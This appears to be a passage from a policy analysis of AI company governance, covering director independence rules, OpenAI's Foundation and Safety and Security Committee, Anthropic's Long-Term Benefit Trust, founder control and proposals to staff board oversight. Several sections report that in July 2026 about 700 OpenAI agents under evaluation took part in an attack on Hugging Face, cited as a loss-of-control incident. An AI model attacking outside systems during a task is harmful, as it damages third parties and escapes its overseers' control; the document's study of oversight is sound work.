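Bret Taylor, who runs Sierra, a large OpenAI customer, would probably not count as independent, because products that depend on OpenAI's models probably bring in more than 5 percent of Sierra's revenue. He would have to leave Sierra or serve as a director who does not count toward the independent majority. Whether Adam D'Angelo's position at Quora disqualified him would depend on how much of Quora's revenue came from Poe and how much of Poe's business relied on OpenAI.

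The two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, would probably pass this part of the test, though they would have to step aside when OpenAI negotiated with their banks. If neither they nor the three directors without listed ties had a forbidden investment elsewhere, OpenAI would have the five directors it needs.

Suppose an OpenAI director is a partner in a data-center fund, and the fund owns a company that rents buildings to several AI developers but not to OpenAI. A rule that counted only OpenAI's suppliers would miss this interest. Under the model clause, the company would be a connected business because it earns more than 25 percent of its revenue from AI developers as a group. If the fund expected $1 billion in profits from these buildings and the director was entitled to 2 percent, the interest would be worth up to $20 million, far above the limit.

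The 25 percent test can still be criticized, because this partner's clearest conflict would concern decisions that affect the whole industry, not just OpenAI. Recusal from those decisions might be enough for an ordinary director, but the public most needs independent judgment on those same decisions.

**An investor in an index fund heavy in technology shares.** Suppose a director has $5 million in a fund that tracks the whole US stock market, and a chip supplier makes up 8 percent of the fund. The largest company in the S&P 500 index has had about that weight in recent years. Full look-through, which treats a fund's holdings as the investor's own, would give the director a $400,000 interest in the supplier and forbid the investment. But if OpenAI accounted for 10 percent of the supplier's value and a delay reduced that part by 10 percent, the director would lose only $4,000, or 0.08 percent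 of the $5 million.

The exemption in paragraph 5 allows this investment, and federal ethics rules would too. The federal test is whether a fund has a stated policy of concentrating on one industry, so a broad fund remains diversified even if technology companies come to dominate it. A fund that invested only in chip makers would not qualify under either rule.

The exemption has a weakness when a decision affects every AI company at once. If such companies made up 40 percent of the fund and their shares fell by 5 percent, the director would lose $100,000. That is a real interest, but millions of people saving for retirement share it on a smaller scale. Forbidding it would limit the board to people who keep their savings in cash or bonds.

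A spouse's job at a rival would not disqualify a director unless it was an executive position, but the spouse's shares in the rival would count as an indirect stake. Suppose the spouse is an engineer who is due to receive $2 million of the rival's shares over the next three years. The couple probably cannot sell them early, so the director would not count as independent unless the spouse gave them up.

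This is the clause's harshest result, because it burdens a career that the director does not control. Section 208 also counts a spouse's shares, but a spouse's ordinary salary creates a financial conflict only if the official's decision could affect that salary or job. The model clause similarly allows a spouse to earn a salary from a rival. The director would still have to keep OpenAI's plans secret from the spouse, and the examiner could intervene if the spouse's work was too closely related to the board's decisions. The field of advanced AI is small, so the objection about losing experts is stronger here than for people who merely own too many shares.

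### What a ban would leave in place

Investors could fairly object that people watch a business more closely when their own money is in it. For this reason, mutual fund law lets directors invest alongside the savers they represent. A director of OpenAI cannot make a comparable investment, because nobody sells shares whose value depends on the public's safety. A director who owns a supplier has a reason to watch OpenAI's spending closely, but mainly to keep it high. Even so, a director with nothing to lose may do very little work.

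A ban on directors' stakes would also not affect anyone else's stakes. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* argues that AI companies have limited their shareholders' influence while giving other groups large claims on future profits. It calls these groups "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will push OpenAI and Anthropic toward profit regardless of the companies' formal governance. Even directors with no investments would still depend on staff and business partners who could lose billions of dollars if the board delayed a model.

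The clause also would not affect the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake, because no director owns the Foundation. The Foundation could reduce the conflict that stake creates by selling shares. It would keep its power to appoint the Group's directors, which Aguilar and Bracy explain comes from a separate class of shares, called Class N. But it would have fewer ordinary votes to stop other shareholders from removing the directors it had chosen.

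## Who appoints the overseers and what they can veto

A director who met every condition of the model clause could still lose their seat over how they voted. Board seats bring pay, status and influence, so directors who want to keep theirs have a reason to please whoever can remove them. If a founder once replaced a director who had opposed a product launch, the others would understand the risk without anyone threatening them. The power to appoint directors is even harder to see at work, because whoever holds it can choose people who already agree with them.

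Voting rules can also protect a chief executive. Delaware law lets a company require more than a simple majority of directors for particular decisions. If a nine-member board needed a two-thirds vote to dismiss its chief executive, six directors would have to agree. A chief executive with a seat on that board could keep the job with the support of three other directors.

People without formal power sometimes decide who sits on a board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the letter that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed after the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. The employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless Altman returned and the directors resigned. They also asked for two new directors by name, including Bret Taylor. Two days later Altman was back and Taylor was chair of a new three-member board. Of the four directors who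 had removed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Taylor now chairs both of OpenAI's boards. He may be entirely independent of Altman, but he joined after Altman's supporters had asked for him.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta give the formal power to choose directors to very different people.

| | OpenAI Group | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most directors | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, though one choice may need a committee's consent | Mark Zuckerberg, through his votes as a shareholder |
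| Are the choosers also directors of the company? | Nine of eleven are | The trustees are a separate body | Yes |
| Who can stop a model's release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, or the Group's board | The company's board | The company's board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace |

### How OpenAI's directors gain and lose their seats

The Foundation's Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. They also mean that the Group generally needs the Foundation's written approval before it creates other shares that can vote in director elections.

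The Foundation's board can end these protections by giving up its Class N shares. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the Foundation must give at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in control of the Group or to a charter amendment that weakens its rights. The Attorney General can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. But the memorandum doesn't include a veto, so an Attorney General who objected would have to persuade the board or go to court.

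The Foundation can remove a Group director by a vote of its own board, and shareholders can do so by a two-thirds majority. Not For Private Gain reports, based on the Group's charter, that the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine.

Investors would find it difficult to remove even one director against the Foundation's wishes. If every share carries one vote and the threshold counts all shares, then when the Foundation held its original 26 percent stake, investors would have needed about 90 percent of the remaining shares, including Microsoft's. New investment has since reduced the Foundation's percentage. Not For Private Gain calculated that it could have fallen to 22.3 percent after a fundraising round in March 2026, which would lower the requirement to about 86 percent of the other shares.

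If investors managed this, the Foundation would still appoint the replacement, but investors could repeat the process. They could clear the whole board in just over two years by removing three directors at once, three more a year later and the last three a year after that. A director who seemed too cautious might therefore worry about investors as well as the Foundation.

*Not For Private Gain* argues that the Attorneys General could intervene if the Foundation's board appointed, or failed to remove, Group directors who undermined the mission. Such a case would be hard to prove if the board could give an ordinary business reason for its choice.

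### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over OpenAI's products. Under the memorandum, a contract between the Foundation and the Group must give the committee an effective right to approve or block the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require precautions or halt a release even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits. For example, if tests put a model just below the level at which company policy requires extra safeguards, the committee could still block its release.

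Safety decisions must be based only on the mission, but Not For Private Gain has pointed out that this rule does not explicitly cover other subjects on which profit and the mission could conflict, such as lobbying. It is also unclear which decisions count as safety decisions, because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. For example, cutting the price of a risky model might double its use, and the company could treat the cut as a safety decision or as ordinary pricing.

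The main public evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony that it twice "formally requested a delay of models". The committee made requests, although it has the authority to give orders. A company that grants a request has not shown how it would respond to an order to withhold its most valuable product. But executives may agree to requests because they know an order could follow.

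A veto over releases also comes too late if a model causes harm during testing. In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating unreleased models, around 700 of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain's review describes several decisions made before the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.

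The committee oversees the development and release of models, so it had grounds to intervene in these decisions. The public does not know whether the committee took part in any of them. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation into the attack.

Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require every AI startup's board to have a safety committee. OpenAI already had one when the attack happened. Under such a law, companies would need to decide who appoints the committee's members and whether its authority begins before a model is ready for release.

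### Paul Christiano's appointment

*Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), an article on the Italian technology site TuttoTech, reports that Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems consistent with human interests, and advised a US government center on AI standards.

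Christiano was appointed in September 2026, about seven weeks before a deadline set by the memorandum. It gave OpenAI one year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board, in addition to the committee's chair. The memorandum required "at least one current NFP director", where NFP means the nonprofit. Read literally, this could mean that someone already on the Foundation's board had to leave the Group's board. Not For Private Gain read it more loosely and encouraged OpenAI to appoint a new person with relevant expertise, as the Foundation then did. Adding Christiano left the number of people who sit on both boards at nine, whereas moving an existing director would have reduced it to eight.

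In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and called these figures subjective. He also wrote that developers should slow down when necessary. Anyone who wanted a compliant overseer would be unlikely to choose him, and his appointment is good evidence that the Foundation will accept a director who says such things openly.

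Christiano still has only one vote. The committee had four members in 2025, and all but Kolter were also directors of the Group. If those seats have not changed, Christiano is the committee's fifth member, and the three Group directors can outvote him and Kolter.

Christiano said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He urged outsiders to judge the company by behavior and results they could verify, which would require OpenAI to reveal more about the committee's work than it has so far.

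### Directors who oversee themselves

Critics object that the Foundation cannot supervise the Group when nearly the same people run both. A decision by the Foundation's eleven directors takes six votes if everyone takes part. To remove anyone from the Group's board, Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of at least four directors who sit on both boards, and those four would be judging a colleague over decisions they had all made together. Six of the shared directors could act without Kolter or Christiano.

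Not For Private Gain argues that the power to appoint and remove directors would be "effectively meaningless" if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company. The power would then mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. In February 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers to help fend off an unwanted takeover bid from Elon Musk. Powers adopted for that purpose could still serve the mission, which a hostile buyer might abandon, but they would also keep the existing directors in place.

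The shared directors have a hard job even if they act in good faith. As directors of the Group, they might approve a sales plan that depends on releasing a model in June, and the next day, as directors of the Foundation, have to decide whether June is too soon. They would know how many customers were waiting and how much money a delay would cost, and would have to disregard both.

The memorandum addresses this problem with annual training for everyone who serves on both boards. The training covers their duties to each organization and is supposed to ensure that they put the mission ahead of private interests. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it together. Training could help directors notice when their role has changed, but it can't make them forget what they want the company to achieve. It is also odd for an officer of the supervised company to help train its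 supervisors.

Taylor's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* gave critics another reason to worry. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Because the question was about research, he may not have been describing the nonprofit's whole purpose. But he chairs both boards, and he didn't mention the nonprofit's power to overrule the company on safety.

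There is a serious case for shared directors. People who attend the Group's meetings know its products, finances and staff, while a separate board would depend on summaries from the executives it was supposed to check. Separate boards could also deadlock. If the Foundation demanded a strategy that the Group's directors thought unworkable, it might have to replace them, and the company could go weeks without settled leadership while it was training powerful models. After the turmoil of 2023, employees and investors would have good reason to fear another fight for control.

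These arguments support having some shared directors, but they don't justify nine out of eleven. Kolter already attends the Group's board and committee meetings as an observer and receives the regular information its directors get, so a person can learn about the business without voting on its sales plans. Deadlock is a real risk, but the Foundation can't do its job if it can never disagree with the Group. A Foundation board with three or four shared directors and a majority from outside the Group would keep most of the knowledge and could dismiss a Group director without needing the votes of that director's colleagues.

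### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body created in 2023, chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company offered shares to the public, the trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Class T pays nothing and generally carries no other votes.

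The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to persuade the directors it had chosen to vote him out, or replace them with others who would. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in German, reports that the trust can also stop company decisions, but the summary at the front of the prospectus lists no such veto. An earlier version of the company's charter required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would have given the trust's directors time to oppose them.

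In practice, the trust's appointees have not always held a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists who held the seven board seats in early October, before the offering. Holders of common shares had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and holders of preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The trust's three appointees could not outvote the other three directors, and Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict.

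The offering may have made it harder for the trust to fill a fourth board seat without the founders' agreement. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that person can join or leave, and HeadTopics expects the founders to control the committee. If this account is right, the trust can be sure of filling only three of the seven seats. If the founders disliked its candidate for the seventh, the trust could have to accept a compromise or an empty seat.

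KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on its nominating committee. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust can elect most of its board. The trust's power over the board has thus allowed an executive to help decide whom the trust may appoint. Anthropic could remove this problem by keeping executives off the committee, as OpenAI must do under its agreement with California.

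Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust chose both, and neither works for Anthropic. The way they were appointed therefore makes them better placed to resist executives than OpenAI's committee, most of whose members probably sit on the board they supervise. But OpenAI's committee has a stronger published veto, and its members must ignore shareholders' interests. Anthropic's directors, like those of any PBC, must balance those interests against the public benefit.

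The trust's future depends partly on documents that Anthropic had not published by early October. Under the charter at that time, converting Class T into ordinary shares required the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other classes. loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust. The prospectus also allows for Class T to disappear or pass to someone else, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as KSL quotes it. In either case, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, but perhaps nobody except shareholders could replace them.

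### What trustees and their directors may own

Anthropic intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested". They receive no shares but earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings, according to an unnamed person cited by the reporter Cory Weinberg. The fees could make a trustee reluctant to upset colleagues, who vote each year on whether to renew that trustee's term. But a fixed fee does not rise when Anthropic sells more, so it creates a much weaker conflict of interest than shares would.

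The trust is supposed to have five members, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, is the chair. Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

The prospectus's opening summary applies the phrase "financially disinterested" only to the trustees, not to the directors they elect, and Nasdaq's independence test allows directors to own shares in their company. So trustees with no stake in Anthropic's profits could elect a director with a large one, unless another rule forbids it. This would partly defeat the purpose of the trust, because the directors, not the trustees, would vote on whether to delay a model.

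The question of indirect stakes also applies to the trustees, who appoint directors. "Financially disinterested" could mean only that a trustee owns no Anthropic shares, or it could also exclude investments in the company's suppliers and competitors. Only the broader reading would disqualify a trustee with $10 million of shares in a company that rents computers to Anthropic. Applying the model clause to both the trustees and the directors they appoint would close the gap for both groups.

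### When founders hold the votes

Anthropic's founders keep substantial power through their company, Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of them can decide how it votes. The founders also have a large financial stake in Anthropic. Each holds more than 240 million ordinary shares, including some stock options, though they have pledged to give 80 percent of their wealth to charity.

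UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that Anthropic has warned investors that their interests may differ from those of the trust and the founders. The founders and the trust can also disagree with each other. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that the trust could hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point.

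Zuckerberg has the final say at Meta. According to Weinberg, he controls more than half of the votes while owning less than 15 percent of the shares. If he insisted on a decision that destroyed $100 billion of Meta's value, other shareholders would bear more than $85 billion of the loss but could not outvote him.

Suppose the founder of an AI company holds enough votes to elect its board alone, and six independent directors on the nine-member board vote to delay a dangerous model. The delay would begin, but at the next annual meeting the founder could replace all six, and the new board could release the model. The directors could not make their decision last, even if they owned no shares in the company, its customers or its suppliers. Knowing this, they might settle for a shorter delay or say nothing.

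Outside shareholders are in no better position. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activists who raised such issues at its annual meetings. A board more independent of Zuckerberg might have acted sooner, though many companies without a controlling founder have also been slow to address harm to their customers.

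Musk's AI company, xAI, is now part of SpaceX, which gave him shares with extra votes before it went public in June 2026. SpaceX's independent directors therefore oversee xAI as one part of a much larger business, and Musk can use his votes against them. A safety committee at SpaceX could review models and recommend delays, but only for as long as Musk allowed it.

Independent directors at a founder-controlled company can still ask for evidence, refuse to approve a deal in which the founder has a personal interest, and resign publicly if the founder ignores them. Founder control also has a safety advantage, because a cautious founder can delay a product without fear that angry investors will take over the board. That protection depends on the founder's judgment, and control may pass to someone else. At Anthropic, once most of the founders have left and their Class F share is gone, directors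 will serve staggered three-year terms so that a new group of investors could not replace them all at once.

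## Money and staff for oversight

Directors who cannot tell when a model is dangerous can make little use of the power to stop its release. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are part-time directors, while the company they oversee employs thousands of people. If the committee had five members who each gave it 300 hours a year, their combined 1,500 hours would be less than one full-time job.

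A single incident could use up most of that time. The agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Not For Private Gain. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 1,170 hours. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The committee could not investigate all of these itself, so it has to rely on summaries written by people who decide what to leave out.

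The usual answer is to give directors a budget that executives cannot cut and employees who report only to the directors. With money but no staff, directors would have to find and brief a new adviser for every question. If their staff depended on the chief executive for pay, they might hear only what the chief executive wanted. Separate staff can help even when executives are honest, because a team that has spent a year building a model may sincerely regard a worrying test result as a minor problem and tell the board so.

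### Where directors can get help

The cheapest staff are employees the company lends to the board. They know the systems and can start immediately, but their careers and often their savings depend on the company. If a delayed release cut OpenAI's share price by 5 percent, an engineer with $3 million of its shares would lose $150,000. Even an engineer without shares might soon return to a manager whose project they had criticized. The board can reduce this pressure by choosing the employees itself and setting their pay during the loan. It can't do much about the shares unless the employees agree to sell them.

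Outside advisers don't need a promotion from the company, but they may want its business again, and they depend on it for access. At OpenAI, for example, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access in September 2026, but the program the company announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four participants.

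Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluators' teams and choose which employees they speak to. Transluce has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo is sending six people for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information from them for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

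Apollo obtained some useful protections. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that its team may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, according to terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

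These terms make it harder for OpenAI to hide a restriction, but they don't remove the restriction. An adviser working for the Safety and Security Committee would be in a stronger position, because if executives withheld a test result, the committee could refuse to approve the model until they handed it over.

Advisers also need enough time. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

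The board's own staff can follow a model from its first training run to its release and remember what executives promised last year. But they too can lose their independence if they hope for a better-paid job at the company or become friends with the engineers they check. The chief executive may also persuade sympathetic directors to cut the staff's budget. A board can limit these risks by giving the head of its staff a fixed term, setting the budget several years ahead and barring staff from joining the company soon after they leave.

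### Redesigning the board

Legal scholars have made similar arguments about ordinary companies for years. In *Board 3.0*, Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon (2019) argue that the typical independent director knows too little about the business, has too few resources and has too little reason to work hard. Their alternative is modeled on private equity firms, which buy companies and appoint directors who study the business closely. Gilson and Gordon would add a few such directors to a listed company's board. These directors would form a committee to review strategy, supported by an office of analysts inside the company.

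Gilson and Gordon would also motivate these directors with long-term holdings of the company's shares. This suits an ordinary company better than OpenAI, where directors with large stakes would lose money by delaying a dangerous model. An AI company could adopt the office of analysts without paying its directors in shares.

Kobi Kastiel and Yaron Nili (2017) argue in *Captured Boards* that even directors with no ties to the chief executive are captive if everything they know about the company comes from management. They propose a "board suite", a separate staff that works for the independent directors, just as senior managers have their own staff. This plan is the easiest to adapt to an AI company because it leaves the board's membership and legal powers unchanged.

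In *Boards-R-Us*, Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson (2014) propose a more radical change, which is to let shareholders elect a firm instead of individuals to serve as the board. The firm could send specialists in finance, law or engineering as the company needed them. It would risk its reputation and money if it did the job badly. A firm that specialized in AI could spread the cost of expert staff across several clients.

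Delaware law requires every director to be a human being, so a firm cannot serve as a company's board. US antitrust law also restricts people from serving as directors of competing companies, so one firm probably could not supply the boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A professional board would still want its client to renew the contract. If OpenAI's shareholders chose the firm, it could lose its largest customer by making a cautious decision.

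Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a safety committee at AI startups, and that committee would also need money. Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies in exchange for shares, usually demand board seats at these startups, and the board approves the budget. If the committee had to ask the board for funds, directors who wanted a quick return could keep it short of staff. The law would need to protect the committee's budget.

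Few large companies have tried any of these designs. The best evidence that giving directors more resources helps comes from private equity. Directors there also have large financial stakes in the result, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the resources alone.

### Rights that some directors already have

American law already requires listed companies to fund their audit committees' advisers. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. Section 301 lets an audit committee hire its own lawyers and other advisers and decide how much funding is appropriate. The company must provide that money, so a chief executive cannot end an investigation by refusing to pay for it.

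The SEC went further for mutual funds in 2004. To use certain common exemptions from the law, a fund must authorize its independent directors to hire employees as well as advisers and experts. The rule doesn't require the directors to hire anyone, so a board that is content with management's reports can go without its own staff.

Neither rule would help the people who review OpenAI's models. If OpenAI Group listed its shares, its audit committee would gain the rights in section 301, but the Safety and Security Committee would not, because it belongs to the Foundation. Anthropic has already listed its shares, and section 301 protects the budget of its audit committee but not that of its safety and risk committee. Either company could use its own rules to give its safety committee the same rights.

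### What AI rules require

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires them to assign responsibility for severe risks, including responsibility for oversight, which can go to a board committee. Under Measure 8.2, they must give the people with these responsibilities appropriate staff, money, information and computing power.

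The inclusion of computing power matters because a committee cannot test a large model without it. But "appropriate" is a vague standard, and the company's own leaders oversee how it allocates resources. A company could reasonably claim to comply even if it gave a large budget to its internal safety team and very little to the directors who supervise that team. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, partly to comply with the code. Not For Private Gain criticizes the framework as weaker than OpenAI's older safety policy, for example because it says only that OpenAI "may" seek input from outsiders.

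The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and five other technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary. OpenAI has said that its agreements with the four outside evaluators support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI already had a safety committee when it signed, so the promise of a committee may change little there unless its members also get their own staff.

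### OpenAI's right to support

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General contains a stronger right than any of these. Paragraph 13 requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including advanced research, AI models and the Group's employees. If the two organizations cannot agree on what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The details are in a separate contract, which the Group cannot end without the Foundation's written consent.

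On paper, this gives the Foundation more than section 301 gives an audit committee. The Foundation could demand a copy of an unreleased model, the computers to test it and engineers to run the tests. The Group could object that a request was unreasonable or would endanger its intellectual property, whose value the arrangements must preserve, but it would not make the final decision.

However, the Foundation's full board makes the final decision, not the Safety and Security Committee. If Kolter and Christiano wanted 20 engineers and the Group refused, the two would again need the votes of at least four directors who sit on both boards. Directors who had just approved the Group's budget might hesitate to add a large expense that could also delay its products.

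Paragraph 13 also doesn't say how much of the support must go to oversight. The memorandum doesn't mention the committee in this context, so *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the text when it says the Foundation is required to staff and resource the committee properly. The Foundation could use all the free support to run its grant programs and still argue that it was serving its mission.

The Foundation has its own money, so it could hire a small team for the committee without borrowing employees or asking the Group for anything. OpenAI announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in health, jobs, community programs and AI resilience.

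### Who works for the Foundation

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 13, partly for this reason and partly because the Foundation had no chief executive. The support contract is not public, and the committee might still have private advisers or regular help from the Group's employees.

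The OpenAI Foundation's known hires have mostly been for its charitable work. It made its first full-time appointments in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads its work on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced grantmaker, leads its work on health. The Foundation later advertised jobs including a chief of staff and an engineer for its program on civil society and philanthropy.

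The OpenAI Foundation has advertised for a *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* who can find talented people and persuade them to start new projects. Grantmaking experience is a plus, as is a record of research on testing or controlling AI models. Someone with that research background could help the committee decide whether OpenAI's tests were adequate, but the job is mainly to help other organizations do research.

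The hiring is consistent with Taylor's testimony that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" without staff dedicated to AI safety research. A supervisor doesn't need a research laboratory, but if nobody at the Foundation can repeat an important test or find a mistake in one, its directors have to trust the result the Group reports.

Christiano's arrival that month gave the committee a director who could do some of this work himself. In his statement on joining, he said he hoped to provide "expertise and assistance". He can ask better questions than most directors, but he can't watch several training runs, review every incident and prepare the other members for a vote alone.

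California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the Group as defendants and alleges that the testing took place "without proper oversight". OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company. A settlement could give the committee its own staff, which would be easier to verify than a promise to take safety more seriously.

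### The annual mission report

Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires the Group to report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain asked for the first report to cover the committee's funding, staff and access to OpenAI's technology. The coalition wanted specific numbers so the public could see whether support grew or shrank from year to year. It also wanted to know whether the Foundation's board had its own lawyers, and whether OpenAI had given the committee more help after the recent incidents.

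The memorandum requires none of these details. It also assigns the report to the Group, so the company would be describing how well equipped its own supervisor was. The Foundation could publish its own account. Useful figures would include how many people work only for the committee, how many are on loan from the Group, how much the committee spent, and how many of its requests the Group refused.

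### What an oversight office might cost

An office for the Safety and Security Committee would not have to be large. The salaries in the illustrative sketch below take into account that OpenAI advertised a job leading its preparations for severe AI risks at about $550,000 a year (Fortune, 2025). The office would pay its staff entirely in cash, because shares in OpenAI would give them a direct stake in the decisions they check.

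| Role | People | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the office | 1 | $1.1 million |
| Researchers who test models and check the company's tests | 6 | $4.5 million |
| Security engineers who check monitoring and test environments | 4 | $2.8 million |
| Investigators who reconstruct incidents | 3 | $1.5 million |
| Lawyers | 2 | $1.2 million |
| Analysts who prepare the committee's papers | 3 | $0.9 million |
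| Outside specialists | As needed | $5 million |
| Secure offices, equipment and other costs | | $3 million |
| Total | 19 | $20 million |

The Group would supply models and computing power under paragraph 13. The $20 million would be at most 2 percent of what the Foundation planned to spend in its first year of large-scale grants. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in September 2026, or about $20 million every three and a half hours.

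The committee would appoint the head of the office for five years, and only the committee could dismiss that person. The Foundation would set the budget three years ahead and let the committee spend more in an emergency. Staff could not join OpenAI or one of its competitors for a year after leaving. This restriction might make recruitment harder, so the office would probably have to pay former staff for part of that year.

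The office would begin work on a model during training. Its researchers might choose ten of the company's 200 safety tests, repeat them and look for unexplained differences. Its investigators would read the original records of a serious incident before the committee accepted management's account. If such an office had existed in June 2026, its staff might have asked why OpenAI's responders thought they could leave the cybersecurity evaluation running after linking suspicious activity to it. They might also have missed the warning, as many people at OpenAI did.

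### Objections to a separate staff

Some duplication of the company's work is useful, because a second team can catch a mistake that the first team has reason to overlook. Executives could complain about the duplication, but nineteen people could not repeat the work of OpenAI's safety and security teams. The office's staff would check a sample, as financial auditors do, and look harder where they found problems. If their test results matched the company's for several years, the committee could shrink the office.

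Delay is a more serious concern. Kolter has testified that the committee's requests for more data have already held up some models, and a larger staff could ask many more questions. But some of those delays may have happened because the requests came just before the final review. A staff researcher who had followed a model for months could ask for the missing data during training. The committee could also limit routine staff reviews to ten working days unless its members vote to extend the deadline.

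An office with its own experts could eventually act like a rival management team. Its head might start telling engineers how to design models, or employees who had lost an argument with their managers might take it to the office. The committee can prevent some of this by letting its staff inspect, test and advise but not give orders. Only the directors could stop a release, and executives would see the office's criticisms and reply before the directors voted.

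Directors would still depend on experts, including their own. A researcher convinced that a model is dangerous may write an alarming summary as readily as an executive writes a reassuring one. Hearing from both would help the committee, especially if the staff had to state how confident they were and what evidence would change their minds.

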